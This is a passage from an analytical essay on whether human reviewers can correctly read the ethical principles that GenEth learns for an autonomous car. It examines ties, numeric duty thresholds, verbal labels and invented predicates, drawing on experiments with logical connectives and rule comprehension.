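Three of the five clauses have a single condition: lane-keeping, collisions or harm. If one action is better on one of these duties and worse on another, each action satisfies a clause and the two tie. The scores in the six cases allow differentials from −2 to 2 for lane-keeping and autonomy and from −4 to 4 for the other three duties. Of the 18,225 possible combinations, 12,995, or 71 percent, are ties. The share of ties in real driving could differ, because some combinations would occur more often than others. But a reviewer who assumes that the principle normally ranks one action above the other is wrong about most of the combinations it covers.

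The ties become inconsistent if the car has a third option, staying in its lane and braking. Braking scores 0 on harm, while hitting the person at full speed scores −2 and swerving to spare them scores 2. Braking ties with swerving because it is two points better on staying in the lane and two points worse on harm. Swerving also ties with hitting the person at full speed, yet braking is strictly better than hitting them at full speed. Anderson and Anderson intend a principle to define a transitive relation that sorts actions into ranked groups of equals. These three actions cannot be sorted that way, and if a program tries to sort them anyway, its answer may depend on which pair it compares first.

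The word "important" in Anderson and Anderson's informal summary suggests that a serious harm would outweigh lane-keeping, but none of the six cases sets the two against each other. The Andersons expect more cases to refine the principle, and GenEth's help system suggests what type of case to add. If an ethicist entered the swerve, GenEth would have to add a condition to clause 1, and the weakest one that would work is prevention of imminent harm ≥ −3. Clause 1 would then favour the action that is better on lane-keeping unless it was four points worse on harm prevention, and an action three points worse would still tie.

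The principle already contains one "unless" of this kind. According to the summary, the car should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. This "unless" comes from the harm condition in clause 4, which stops the clause from applying when taking control is two or more points worse on harm. But the condition limits only clause 4. If the driver who is speeding to the hospital also weaves in and out of the lane, clause 1 applies, and taking control ties with leaving the driver alone. Readers of the summary would not expect this, because its "unless" seems to exempt the drive to the hospital altogether.

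### What people take the words to mean

Khemlani, Orenes and Johnson-Laird (2014) tested how people without special training understand such statements in *The negations of conjunctions, conditionals, and disjunctions*. They told 22 English-speaking adults what a man called Bob had asserted or denied about his clothes, such as "he wore a yellow shirt or he wore blue pants". The participants then chose which of four combinations were possible: both parts true, only the first, only the second, or neither.

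| Bob's statement | Combinations logic allows | Participants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted "A and B" | 1 | 86% correct |
| Asserted "A or B" | 3 | 59% allowed one or the other but not both; 9% also allowed both |
| Asserted "if A then B" | 3 | 45% correct; 18% read it as "if and only if" |
| Denied "A and B" | 3 | 18% correct; 45% allowed only "neither" |
| Denied "A or B" | 1 | 86% correct |
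| Denied "if A then B" | 1 | 14% correct; 59% read it as "if A then not B" |

Khemlani and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of possibilities a person has to keep in mind. "A and B" allows one possibility and its denial allows three, while "A or B" allows three and its denial allows one. People tend to think of one possibility and stop. A rival theory, in which people apply formal rules of inference, predicts that denying "or" is harder than denying "and", but the results showed the opposite.

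In a second experiment, 21 other people wrote their own denials. They correctly denied 67 percent of the "or" statements and none of the "and" statements. With samples this small, one person shifts a percentage in the table by nearly five points, but the difference between "and" and "or" is far too large for that to matter.

The "or" in a GenEth principle allows more than one clause to apply. In Case 4, with the hay bale, taking control is better on both collisions and harm, so clauses 2 and 3 both apply. Someone who read "or" as "one but not both" would have to conclude that neither clause counts. Few reviewers would draw that conclusion, and the wording "at least one of these holds" would rule it out, but GenEth prints only "or".

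Denials are a more serious problem. To show that an action is not preferable, a reviewer has to show that every clause fails. This means denying an "or", which people handle well. But each clause is an "and", so it fails if any one of its conditions fails. For a particular case, the reviewer can check the conditions one by one. It is much harder to say in general when clause 5 does not apply, because its four conditions can fail in fifteen different combinations. A reviewer who behaved like the largest group in the experiment would think only of the combination in which all four fail.

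Clause 1 amounts to "if an action is at least one point better on lane-keeping, it is preferable". To refute it, a reviewer needs a case in which an action is that much better on lane-keeping but should not be preferred. In the results for "if", however, most participants took the denial of a rule to be the opposite rule. For clause 1, that would be "if an action is at least one point better on lane-keeping, it is *not* preferable". An ethicist who considers only that rule may find it absurd and let clause 1 stand.

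The meaning of "and" depends on what it joins. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) cites experiments by Hertwig and colleagues in which about half the participants found "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" ambiguous. Misreading of this kind explains part of the preference for long rules that Fürnkranz and colleagues observed. Reviewers are probably less likely to misread "and" in a GenEth clause, because every condition concerns the same two actions and there are no groups of people to add together.

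### What readers leave out of the picture

Some descriptions mislead almost everybody. *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, 2013) gives the example "It's red and it's square, or else it's red", where "or else" means that exactly one of the two parts is true. Most participants thought a red square fitted this description, but it doesn't, because it makes both parts true. The description fits only something red that isn't square.

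Goodwin and Johnson-Laird explain this by proposing that people build *mental models*, simple representations of the possibilities in which a statement is true. Each model includes the parts of the statement that are true in that possibility and leaves out the parts that are false. People did better when their general knowledge ruled out the misleading model. For example, given "It's red and it's green, or else it's red", they know that a thing of one colour can't be both red and green, so they discard the first part.

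GenEth's "or" is inclusive and does not create this illusion, but the habit behind the illusion may still explain why the swerve is easy to miss. Someone who reads clause 1 will probably imagine a car returning to its lane on an otherwise ordinary road, with no pedestrian, because the clause doesn't mention one. This is an extrapolation from coloured shapes to ethics, but it fits what is known about how people read descriptions. It also implies that the conditions a clause omits matter as much as those it states.

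### Learning a concept from examples

Most experiments on logical form have studied a different task, in which people work out the rule from examples. Bruner, Goodnow and Austin began this line of research in the 1950s, and the early studies found that people learn concepts based on "and" more easily than concepts based on "or". In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins moved from two features to three, using objects that varied in features such as shape, size and colour, each with two possible values. Each concept included four of the eight possible objects, and every such concept belongs to one of six types.

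The table below describes the types using features that are either present or absent. Its last three columns give measures that later researchers have proposed to explain the order of difficulty.

| Type | What belongs to the concept | Difficulty | Feldman's formula length | Corrected length | Mental models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Objects without feature A | Easiest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | Objects with both A and B, or neither | Second | 4 | 4 | 2 |
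| III | Objects without B if they have C, and without A if they don't | Middle | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| IV | Objects with at most one of the three features | Middle | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| V | Objects without A, but reversed when B and C are both present | Middle | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | Objects with none or exactly two of the features | Hardest | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Feldman (2000) proposed in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* that the difficulty of a concept depends on its *Boolean complexity*, the number of feature mentions in the shortest equivalent formula built from "and", "or" and "not". "Large and red, or large and not red" is equivalent to "large", so its complexity is 1. "Both large and red, or neither" has to mention each feature twice, so its complexity is 4.

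Feldman tested 41 types of concept on 215 people, using drawings of amoebas that differed in three or four features. Participants saw all the examples and non-examples of a species together for 10 to 20 seconds, then saw each amoeba separately and said whether it belonged. They did worse as Boolean complexity rose and when the examples outnumbered the non-examples. Together, the two effects explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

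The second effect could explain why "and" is easier than "or". Both have a complexity of 2, but "large and red" describes one of the four possible combinations of two features, while "large or red" describes three. GenEth's principles are at a disadvantage here because the program starts with a principle that covers everything and removes as little as it can. The driving principle makes the first action preferable in 86 percent of the possible combinations of differentials. Someone learning it from examples would probably do better to learn the other 14 percent.

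Boolean complexity did not hold up well as a law. In *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, Vigo (2006) showed that some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest possible. The correct formula for type III is as short as the one for type II, although people find type III harder. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird add that the predictions get worse if formulas may include "or else", which there is no good reason to forbid. In their experiments, people learned which positions of three switches turned on a light and then described the rule. Only 2 percent of the descriptions were as short as possible. Many used ideas outside Boolean logic, such as two switches being "in the same position", and one such idea could make a difficult concept easy.

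Looking for a shorter formula would hardly help with the driving principle. Clauses 4 and 5 both require prevention of imminent harm to be at least −1. Stating this condition once reduces the total from nine conditions to eight, but it puts an "or" inside an "and".

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird prefer to count mental models after removing irrelevant features. If a disease occurs with fever and a rash whether or not the patient has a headache, the models with and without a headache become one. The resulting count explains 57 percent of the variation in Feldman's data, compared with about 50 percent for a revised version of Feldman's theory. This lead is modest, and they are comparing their own theory with its rivals. But their models closely resemble disjunctive normal form with the irrelevant conditions left out, the form in which GenEth prints a principle. By this measure, the difficulty of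 the driving principle depends mainly on its five clauses, although the measure was designed for features with two values, not for graded duties.

Recent work with language models makes it less certain that people's rules are Boolean formulas. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) uses an earlier experiment in which people worked out the meaning of an invented adjective, such as "wudsy", from sets of one to five shapes, with feedback after each set. Some rules were Boolean, such as "blue or small, but not both", and others compared objects, such as "the same shape as a yellow object". The best earlier account of people's answers came from Bayesian models that start with a set of logical operations and search for a formula that fits the examples. Loo and colleagues gave language models the same task in words. The language models had no logical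 operations built in, but they fitted people's answers at least as well as the Bayesian models did and made different predictions about which rules people infer.

This weakens the case for using a formula's length to measure how hard people find it, since a good account of the data may not need formulas. It doesn't show that a language model could stand in for a human reviewer, because the comparison was of how people and models arrive at a rule, and a reviewer is given the rule at the start.

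### Reading a rule that is already written

Feldman's participants had to find a rule, remember it and apply it after seeing the examples for a few seconds. A reviewer only has to apply the rule and can reread it as often as necessary, so some of the difficulty must disappear. For example, students in Muggleton and colleagues' chemistry experiment could use a rule that they had failed to discover.

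In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2019), Booth, Muise and Shah directly tested how well people read logical explanations. They built software agents for highway driving, emergency triage and a hand game called chopsticks, and generated explanations of when each agent takes a given action. One driving agent, for instance, merges left when there is no vehicle to its left and there is one in front or to its right. Participants saw a situation and an explanation and decided whether the agent would take the action. Each answered 60 questions, and the researchers recorded accuracy, time and confidence.

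They also included agents that behave badly, such as a car that merges left when another vehicle is there. Participants who relied on common sense would get these wrong, so they had to read the explanation. A test of an ethical principle also needs to keep participants from relying on common sense, and including agents that behave badly is a practical way to do that.

Booth and colleagues translated each explanation into several equivalent logical forms. Disjunctive normal form was not significantly easier to read than the others, although designers of interpretable systems generally assume that it is easy, and the researchers had therefore expected people to be fastest, most accurate and most confident with it. The subject matter, the size of the formula and negated connectives such as "not both of" had significant effects. The researchers dropped two of the forms because they produced explanations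 so long that people in the pilot studies refused to engage with them.

Size and negation therefore matter for reading as well as learning. The advantage of "and" over "or" carries over in part, since Khemlani and colleagues' participants were reading statements and found a plain "or" much harder than a plain "and". Feldman's formula lengths are a poor guide to reading, partly because the measure failed even for learning and partly because a reader must deal with the formula on the page, not its shortest equivalent. The result on disjunctive normal form matters most for GenEth's principles. It removes one reason to think they are easy to read, but does not suggest that another arrangement of the same logic would be much better.

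However, Booth and colleagues' wording is worth copying. They set out the explanations as indented lists and replaced "and" with "all of" and "or" with "one or more of", so their participants did not have to wonder whether "or" allowed both.

### Rules with exceptions

People often describe a complicated concept as a simple rule with exceptions. Type V in Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's experiments has this structure. A rule based on a single feature is the easiest of their six types, but Type V reverses the answer for two of the eight objects, which moves it into the middle group. RULEX, a computer model of learning that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird discuss, stores concepts as rules and exceptions. It predicts difficulty from the number of exceptions each person has stored and the number of features involved. It reproduces the order of the six types, but there is no simple way to extend it to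 Feldman's larger set.

Disjunctive normal form has no place for a general exception, so a GenEth principle can express one only by repeating a condition in every clause that needs it. *A Multi-Objective Anytime Rule Mining System to Ease Iterative Feedback* (2018) proposes a format that avoids this repetition. It consists of a list of clauses joined by "or", the word "except", and a second list of clauses. The rule set applies if at least one clause before "except" holds and none after it does. The rationale is that when a concept is awkward to state, its opposite may be easier to state.

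This format would improve the driving principle considerably. Suppose the principle ended with "except when prevention of imminent harm is −2 or lower". The harm conditions in clauses 4 and 5 would be unnecessary, so the principle would have eight conditions instead of nine. With the same exception written in GenEth's format, it would need eleven. All six cases would keep their verdicts. Swerving to spare the pedestrian would be strictly better than braking, and braking would be strictly better than hitting the person at full speed. The car would not interfere with the driver who is on the way to hospital, even if that driver was weaving. Ties would fall from 71 to 27 percent of the possible combinations.

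The drawback is that reviewers can no longer decide a case from one clause alone. A reviewer who finds that clause 1 applies must still read to the end of the principle, and one who forgets will get exactly the dangerous cases wrong. Exceptions with several conditions would be harder still, because ruling one out means denying an "and". Ruling out several exceptions with one condition each only means denying an "or", which nearly all of Khemlani and colleagues' participants managed.

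Such an exception would also be a substantial ethical commitment, because an action two points worse on harm could never be preferable, whatever its other advantages. Cases 3, 4 and 6 are consistent with this, since in each the ethicist rejected an action that was better on speed or autonomy but at least two points worse on harm. But none of the six cases sets harm against lane-keeping or collisions.

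## Numeric thresholds on duties

A reviewer can't judge an exception for actions that score −2 or lower on preventing harm without knowing what −2 stands for. The same is true of every condition in the driving principle. Even "Respect for driver autonomy ≥ −1", which looks like one of the simplest parts of clause 5, can be misread in several ways.

### What "at least −1" means

The −1 limit applies to a duty differential, not to either action's own score. Taking control never meets this condition on autonomy in the six driving cases, because it scores −1 each time and leaving the driver alone scores 1, a difference of −2. Someone who applies the threshold to the action's own score will conclude that taking control always meets it. In Case 1, where the driver moves into a clear lane, this mistake would make clause 5 apply to both actions and turn the ethicist's verdict into a tie.

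Negative thresholds can also mislead reviewers. A negative threshold on autonomy sets how much autonomy an action may lose, but the condition can sound like a demand for more.

The points have no unit. An ethicist chooses them, and a point of autonomy has no fixed relation to a point of harm. This matters less than one might expect, because the principle never adds points from different duties. But subtracting scores assumes that the points within a duty are evenly spaced. In Case 4, with the hay bale, both actions violate the duty to prevent collisions. Taking control scores −1 and leaving the driver alone scores −2, so the differential is 1. An action that avoided a minor collision altogether, scoring 0 against −1, would also get a differential of 1. A reviewer may think that avoiding a crash matters more than softening one, but will not learn from reading clause 2 that it treats the two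 improvements as equal.

Finally, a duty to minimise a feature reverses the sign of that feature's degree. The driving example avoids this because it has only features to maximise, including "prevention of imminent harm". If the ethicist had entered harm itself, GenEth would have inferred a duty to minimise it, and an action with a harm degree of 2 would score −2 on that duty. A threshold of "at least 1" would then require *less* harm than the alternative causes. GenEth's printed clauses put "Max" before each driving duty, so the only indication of the reversal would presumably be "Min" in its place.

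### Four thresholds that fit equally well

GenEth favors general rules, so it set the autonomy threshold at −1 after Case 1. Thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 would also have separated the positive case (2) from the negative one (−2). The table shows what each threshold would mean if the principle had no other conditions, as was true at that stage.

| Threshold | First action 2 points better on autonomy | First action 1 point better | Equal on autonomy |
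|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | First is preferable | Tie | Tie |
| 0 | First is preferable | First is preferable | Tie |
| 1 | First is preferable | First is preferable | Neither is preferable |
| 2 | First is preferable | Neither is preferable | Neither is preferable |

Choosing between the thresholds is an ethical decision about whether a one-point advantage in autonomy should settle a case when nothing else differs. That advantage is enough with thresholds of 0 and 1 but not with −1 and 2. Case 1 contains no evidence either way.

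For the two actions in the example, a threshold of −1 and a threshold of 0 give the same result. Taking control always scores −1 on autonomy and leaving the driver alone always scores 1, so the differential is always 2 or −2. But suppose a manufacturer adds a third action, sounding a warning, and the ethicist scores it 0. On an empty road with a careful driver, a threshold of −1 makes the warning and silence equally good, so the car may do either. A threshold of 0 would require it to stay silent. A reviewer can't tell from the printed clause that 0 would have fitted the evidence just as well.

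The thresholds in the finished principle are even less certain. In clause 5, the six cases are consistent with a lane-keeping threshold of −1 or 0, an autonomy threshold from −1 to 2, a speed threshold from −3 to 0 and a harm threshold of −1 or 0, which gives 64 possible versions of the clause. The strictest version favours an action only if it is at least two points better on autonomy and no worse on lane-keeping, speed or harm, which is close to the ethicist's decision in Case 1. The printed version accepts an action that is a point worse on all four.

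The range for speed also shows that the printed clause is stricter than necessary. GenEth printed a threshold of −1, although −3 would have excluded every negative case. A reviewer who knew that the program is biased toward general rules would infer that the ethicist had rejected some action for being two points worse on speed. There is no such case, and in Case 3, the drive to the hospital, the ethicist *preferred* an action that was two points worse on speed. Anderson and Anderson do not comment on this. The −1 would be the most general choice if Case 5 had scored speed at one degree either way instead of two, so the program may have run on slightly different numbers from those in the paper.

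### When the scale widens

GenEth sets the range of each duty from the cases it has been given. After three cases, every score was −1, 0 or 1. For Case 4, the ethicist needed scores of 2 and −2 for harm and −2 for collisions, so GenEth widened both scales to run from −2 to 2 and their differentials to run from −4 to 4.

When the ethicist entered Case 3, leaving the driver alone scored 1 on preventing harm and taking control scored −1, which were then the two ends of the scale. After Case 4, those scores are no longer the extremes. In the trace that Anderson and Anderson published, nobody rescores Case 3, and it keeps its differential of 2 in the final library. A reviewer who later reads the library will see two points out of a possible four and may conclude that the ethicist thought the hospital trip half as serious as the hay bale. That may be correct, or the ethicist may have had no higher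 number to give at the time.

Case 6 is odder, because the ethicist scored it after the scale had widened. A person is about to be run over, yet the scores for harm are only 1 and −1, which makes hitting a pedestrian half as bad as being hit from behind after braking for a hay bale.

These scores determine where the thresholds fall. After four cases, the clause that protects autonomy had three conditions: staying in lane ≥ −1, respect for driver autonomy ≥ −1 and prevention of imminent harm ≥ −3. The −3 was the weakest limit that excluded the rejected action in Case 4. On the new scale, it excludes only the worst possible differential. A reader who assumed the old scale, which stopped at −2, would think this condition could never fail. If the car had met the pedestrian of Case 6 at this stage, leaving the driver in control would have been two points better on autonomy and two points worse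 on harm. All three conditions would have held and no clause would have favoured taking control, so the car would have let the driver run the pedestrian over.

Adding Case 6 fixed this, and the final threshold is −1. But the fix depends on the low score given to the danger to the pedestrian. If the ethicist had scored it at 2 and −2, the rejected action would have been four points worse on harm, the existing threshold of −3 would have excluded it, and GenEth would not have tightened the clause. Scoring one harm as more serious can therefore leave the rule more tolerant of lesser harms, because the program makes the threshold only as strict as it needs to be to exclude the mildest rejected harm. Few reviewers would guess this from the clause, and an ethicist who raised the score out of concern for pedestrians would get a more permissive rule.

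Widening the scale can also change what a clause permits without changing its wording. Clause 1 (staying in lane ≥ 1) has no harm condition, so the action it favours can be as bad on harm as the scale allows. That limit was two points worse than the alternative after three cases and four points worse after the fourth. A reviewer who had approved the clause earlier would see the same text and have no reason to look at it again.

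### Numbers and categories in experiments

No study seems to have tested how people read thresholds on ethical duties. The closest evidence comes from research on features with numeric values and features with a few named values, such as "full" and "empty".

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, showed 127 people the decisions of an invented app that estimates whether somebody is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used two categorical features (gender and whether the stomach was full) and three numeric ones (weight, number of drinks and how long the person had been drinking). Participants predicted the app's decision in 40 cases, with feedback after each one, and then in another 40 without feedback, where they had to focus on one named feature at a time.

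People did better with the categorical features than with the numeric ones (weight, drinks and duration), and improved only on the categorical features from the first set to the second. After 40 rounds of feedback, they were no better at predicting decisions from the numeric features than when they started. In the first set, however, only gender was easier than the numeric features, and stomach-fullness was not.

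Warren and colleagues also compared types of explanation. One group saw what would have changed the decision (for example, that three drinks instead of four would have kept John within the limit). Another saw only the relevant fact ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group saw only the outcome. Average accuracy was 64 percent in the first group, 61 percent in the second and 59 percent in the control group. Only the difference between the first group and the control group was significant. Showing people what would have changed the decision helped only a little, and it did not remove the disadvantage of numeric features. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), reports this experiment and two more, with 136 and 211 people, and concludes that people understand explanations about categorical features more easily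 than those about numeric features.

The results are less discouraging for GenEth than they look. In the second set, accuracy fell as the number of different values a feature took rose. Gender and stomach-fullness took two values, drinks four, weight 36 and duration 60, and accuracy for drinks was in the middle. Warren and colleagues therefore suspect that the variety of values causes the difficulty, and that people may be able to keep track of at least four. Duty scores in the driving example take three or five values and their differentials five or nine, much closer to drinks than to weight. A duty scale that widens with each difficult case would gradually lose this advantage.

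The experiment also tested a different skill from the one a reviewer needs, because participants had to form an impression of the app's formula from cases, whereas a reviewer can read the threshold. But the reviewer has to interpret degrees of respect for autonomy, which are less familiar quantities than drinks and kilograms.

Rewording a numeric condition while keeping its numbers probably does little to help reviewers understand it. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, had 213 people adjust an imaginary machine to produce a soft-boiled egg. Advice about which settings to change came as a list of rules with numeric ranges, as sentences containing the same ranges or as a bar chart. Participants succeeded more often and in fewer attempts with any of these formats than with no explanation, and no format was better than the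 others. Participants could try a setting, see the result and try again up to five times. A reviewer reading "≥ −1" gets no such feedback, so a misreading can go uncorrected.

### Words in place of numbers

A more radical option is to replace the numbers with words such as "slightly worse" or "much better". An early robot version of the Andersons' approach already took some of its input in words. According to Anderson and Anderson, the robot's overseer stated whether missing a dose of medication could cause no harm, some harm or considerable harm, and how many hours the harm would take to develop. The system turned these answers into duty levels that changed over time.

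The driving principle's thresholds would be easy to put into words because they are all 1 or −1, and with whole numbers "at least 1" means exactly "better". In words, clause 5 would say that an action is preferable if it is at most slightly worse than the alternative on lane-keeping, autonomy, speed and harm. The oddity would be obvious, and a reviewer would be more likely to ask why an action that is worse on everything should count as preferable.

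Some evidence suggests that labels help people use figures they would otherwise ignore. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for developers of patient decision aids, describes studies that added labels such as "poor" and "excellent" to figures on the quality of care. With the labels, people gave the figures more weight in their judgments, and those less comfortable with numbers relied less on their mood, which was irrelevant to the judgment.

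Replacing a number with a label such as "high" hides where the threshold falls. Warren, Smyth and Keane, in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, wrote a program that turns numeric explanations into categorical ones. One version splits each feature at its median, so if the median weight is 94 kg, both 100 kg and 115 kg become "high". An explanation that a person of 115 kg would have got a different decision from one of 100 kg is then lost. When the researchers required every difference to survive the labelling, the program could explain only about 39 percent of cases on average across seven datasets. Another version uses "higher" and "lower", which keeps the direction of each difference but not its size. These tests measured how often the program could produce an explanation, not whether people understood it.

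In an ethical principle, "slightly worse" would also mean different things for different duties, because one point is half the greatest possible loss on autonomy but a quarter of the greatest possible loss on harm. GenEth learns its thresholds from cases, so there may be no natural words for them. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) makes this objection to fuzzy rules, which use terms such as "high" with gradual boundaries. If a program learns the boundaries from data, it isn't clear that they match any meaningful label, let alone one different users would understand in the same way. The harm threshold that went from −3 to −1 in two cases, for example, would have needed a new word each time.

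People differ in how they understand words for quantities, though most of the research is about probabilities. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, found that individuals put "rare" anywhere from 0 to 80 percent and "common" anywhere from 10 to 100 percent. Such words can also lead people to systematically overestimate a risk. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its frequency at 34.2 percent on average, while those who read the equivalent number estimated 8.1 percent.

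Printing the numeric range next to a probability word helps readers considerably. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. People's ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32 percent on average when they saw only words, and by 66 percent when the official range followed the word in brackets. Neither a link to a table of definitions nor a pop-up definition made much difference, which suggests that a glossary at the back of a principle would not be enough.

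A label can't make up for not understanding the number, though. Vromans, Bol and colleagues (2024), in *"R" you getting this?*, tested 1,168 Dutch adults on the reproduction number of COVID-19, the average number of people one infected person infects. Like a duty differential, it is an unfamiliar number with a critical value, in this case 1, above which cases increase. About 56 percent interpreted it correctly, and a scale coloured green, orange and red did not raise that figure. This is weak evidence against labels, because participants had to calculate how many people 100 carriers would infect, and a colour doesn't help with that.

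Labels may also distort a reviewer's priorities. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* recommends defining the cut-offs for "high", "medium" and "low" precisely, and warns that a label can make one element seem all-important when other factors matter too. A reviewer who reads "better on lane-keeping" in clause 1 might well think lane-keeping is the overriding concern.

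The best available compromise is probably a word followed by the number in brackets, such as "at most slightly worse on autonomy (one point)". But Wintle and colleagues' readers already knew what 20 percent meant, whereas nobody knows what a point of autonomy is without seeing a case that shows it. Every threshold in the principle is 1 or −1, but the driving library has no such case, since the only one-point difference in the six cases is in the collision score in Case 4.

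## Names of duties and intermediate concepts

Replacing the name of each duty with a letter would change clause 1 of the driving principle from "staying in lane ≥ 1" to "B ≥ 1". GenEth would have induced the same clause, because it works on the integers and does not use the names in its search. But a reviewer could not tell whether "B ≥ 1" was a sensible rule or a terrible one. Anyone who criticises the original clause on ethical grounds is relying on the name "staying in lane" and on what people already know about lanes.

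Some ILP systems also define intermediate concepts for which nobody supplied a word, called *invented predicates*, and reuse them in their rules. Suppose a system is given only the relations "mother" and "father" and has to learn what a grandparent is. It can write four clauses, one for each combination of mother and father, or it can define a new relation, "X is the mother or the father of Y", and write a single clause that uses it twice. People will recognise the new relation as "parent", but the system prints a placeholder such as "p1".

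GenEth's principles contain no invented predicates, since every condition tests a duty directly. Adding invented predicates would be an obvious way to shorten a principle that is too long, so it matters whether they also make rules easier to read.

### Family relations under familiar and meaningless names

Before their chemistry task, Muggleton and colleagues ran an experiment on family relations that tested both familiar names and invented predicates. They gave 78 cognitive science students four short Prolog programs defining grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. This count excludes another nine students who dropped out or answered "don't know" too often. Each program called its relation "p", so the students had to work out its meaning from the clauses. They answered seven questions about each program, such as whether p held between Bill and Bob.

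Some students saw programs that used "mother", "father" and ordinary first names, while others saw the same programs with "q1", "q2" and two-letter codes instead. Every student received two programs with the additional concept p1, meaning parent, and two without it. The researchers asked the students to suggest a name for each relation, either before or after the seven questions.

The table shows how much the additional concept shortened each program, and the students' average scores out of seven. The number of students is in brackets.

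| Relation | Conditions without "parent" | Conditions with "parent" | Score if named correctly | Score if named wrongly | Score if not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 4 | 4 | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 8 | 4 | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 24 | 5 | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 6 | 5 | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

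For all four relations, students who named the relation correctly scored significantly higher than those who named it wrongly. The gap was widest for ancestor, whose definition refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor). Students also did worst on ancestor, although its program was among the shorter ones. They did best on great-grandparent, which was by far the longest program for those who saw it without the additional concept. Practice may have helped, because everyone took the programs in the same order, but length was a poor guide to difficulty here. Ethical principles of the GenEth kind never refer to themselves as the definition of ancestor does.

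These scores don't show that finding a name makes a rule easier to use, because a student who has understood a program can both name it and answer questions about it. If naming helped, students who had to suggest a name first should have done better, but in general they didn't. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students, however, some wrote names for the relations on their papers before answering without being told to, so strong readers apparently find this useful.

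Comparing familiar with meaningless names gives better evidence, because the researchers chose which names each student saw. Average scores were higher with familiar names for all four relations, but the difference was significant only for grandfather, where it was about one and a half points. It narrowly missed significance for great-grandparent.

In the manuscript, the grandfather program that includes the additional concept has its two conditions the wrong way round. It requires X to be a parent of Z and Z to be the father of Y, so X is a paternal grandparent and could be a grandmother. Muggleton and colleagues do not mention this, and it may be only a printing error. If the students saw the same clause, some of them were naming and applying a different relation from the others. That could help explain why only 28 of the 78 gave the right name, and why the effect of familiar names on this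 program depended on whether it included the additional concept.

The additional concept did not help in general. Its clearest benefit was for great-grandparent, where it reduced eight clauses to three, but this benefit appeared only among students who saw meaningless names and answered the questions before suggesting a name. They scored about 1.6 points higher with the concept than without it, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.09).

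The chemistry task in the second experiment was the grandparent program with the names changed. Two reactions replaced mother and father, and "exothermic" replaced grandparent, although the rule had nothing to do with heat. Only 13 of the 22 students who had to find the rule wrote one down, and many of the wrong answers excluded positive examples or included negative ones. Even with the learned clauses, the two groups of students averaged only 5.24 and 4.33 out of seven.

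Students in the family experiment averaged about 5.9 on the same logic. The comparison is loose because they were different people, saw the facts drawn as a family tree, and in many cases worked with familiar names or the additional concept. But the difference is in the direction we would expect if people understand a rule partly by recognising something they already know.

### When an additional concept is worth its cost

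Lage and colleagues' result seems to point the other way. In their experiments about aliens, some rule sets relied on one, three or five intermediate concepts, each a combination of facts about the alien. One version named each concept and defined it on a separate line, while the other gave the definition in full wherever the rules used the concept.

Participants were faster when the concepts had no names, by 13 seconds for medicines and 8 seconds for recipes, even though the lines were longer. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. The increase of about six seconds per concept is an average over both versions, so part of it comes from the additional logic, which a reader has to work through whether or not it has a name. Writing the definitions out lowered the estimated odds of a right answer by 16 to 22 percent, but these differences were not statistically significant.

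The two findings are compatible. One is about time and the other about correct answers, and the benefit Muggleton and colleagues found was small and uncertain. The experiments also differ in three ways that would make a named concept more useful in one than in the other.

The first is how much writing the concept saves. "Parent" means mother or father, and the kind of Prolog clause the students saw could not contain an "or". Replacing "parent" with its definition therefore turns a clause that uses it $k$ times into $2^k$ clauses, so great-grandparent, which uses it three times, needs eight. Lage and colleagues' rules allowed "or" within a line, and each concept appeared only twice, so writing it out made the lines longer without adding more lines.

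Second, the students answered seven questions about each program, so they could learn what p1 meant once and reuse it. Lage and colleagues' participants were asked about a different alien in every question and had to look up the definitions again each time.

The third difference is familiarity. A student who recognises p1 as "parent" no longer needs its definition, but people have no existing concept for an arbitrary combination of an alien's symptoms. Lage and colleagues suggest that familiarity might matter, and that an explicit definition may slow people down because they have to consult two lines instead of one.

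An intermediate concept would be no use in the driving principle as it stands. Naming the harm condition that clauses 4 and 5 share would put a name in place of the condition in each clause and add a definition, raising the total from nine conditions to ten. Concepts become worthwhile when long combinations of conditions recur. If the four conditions of clause 5 appeared in three clauses, writing them out each time would take twelve conditions, and naming them would take seven.

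Somebody would still have to find a suitable name. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had language models suggest names for relations in small logic programs, then had four of the models and 14 people score the suggestions. The people gave the highest scores to the correct names for family relations. But four of them gave full marks to "ancestor" as a name for "parent", and four more gave it half marks. The scoring rules allowed half marks for a name that was correct but too general. Full marks were unjustified, because a reader who trusted the name would expect the rule to cover great-grandparents.

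More worryingly, the models that acted as judges preferred a name that meant "is divisible by" for a relation that meant "is a divisor of", which reverses it. The human judges chose correctly. These models were from early 2025, and current ones would probably avoid this mistake, but a reversed name would be particularly damaging in ethics. If an invented concept that measured safety were named "danger", every clause that used it would appear to recommend the opposite of what it does. Gentili and colleagues also tried real chemistry rules with 24 relations to name, and could not tell without a chemist whether many of the suggested names were meaningful.

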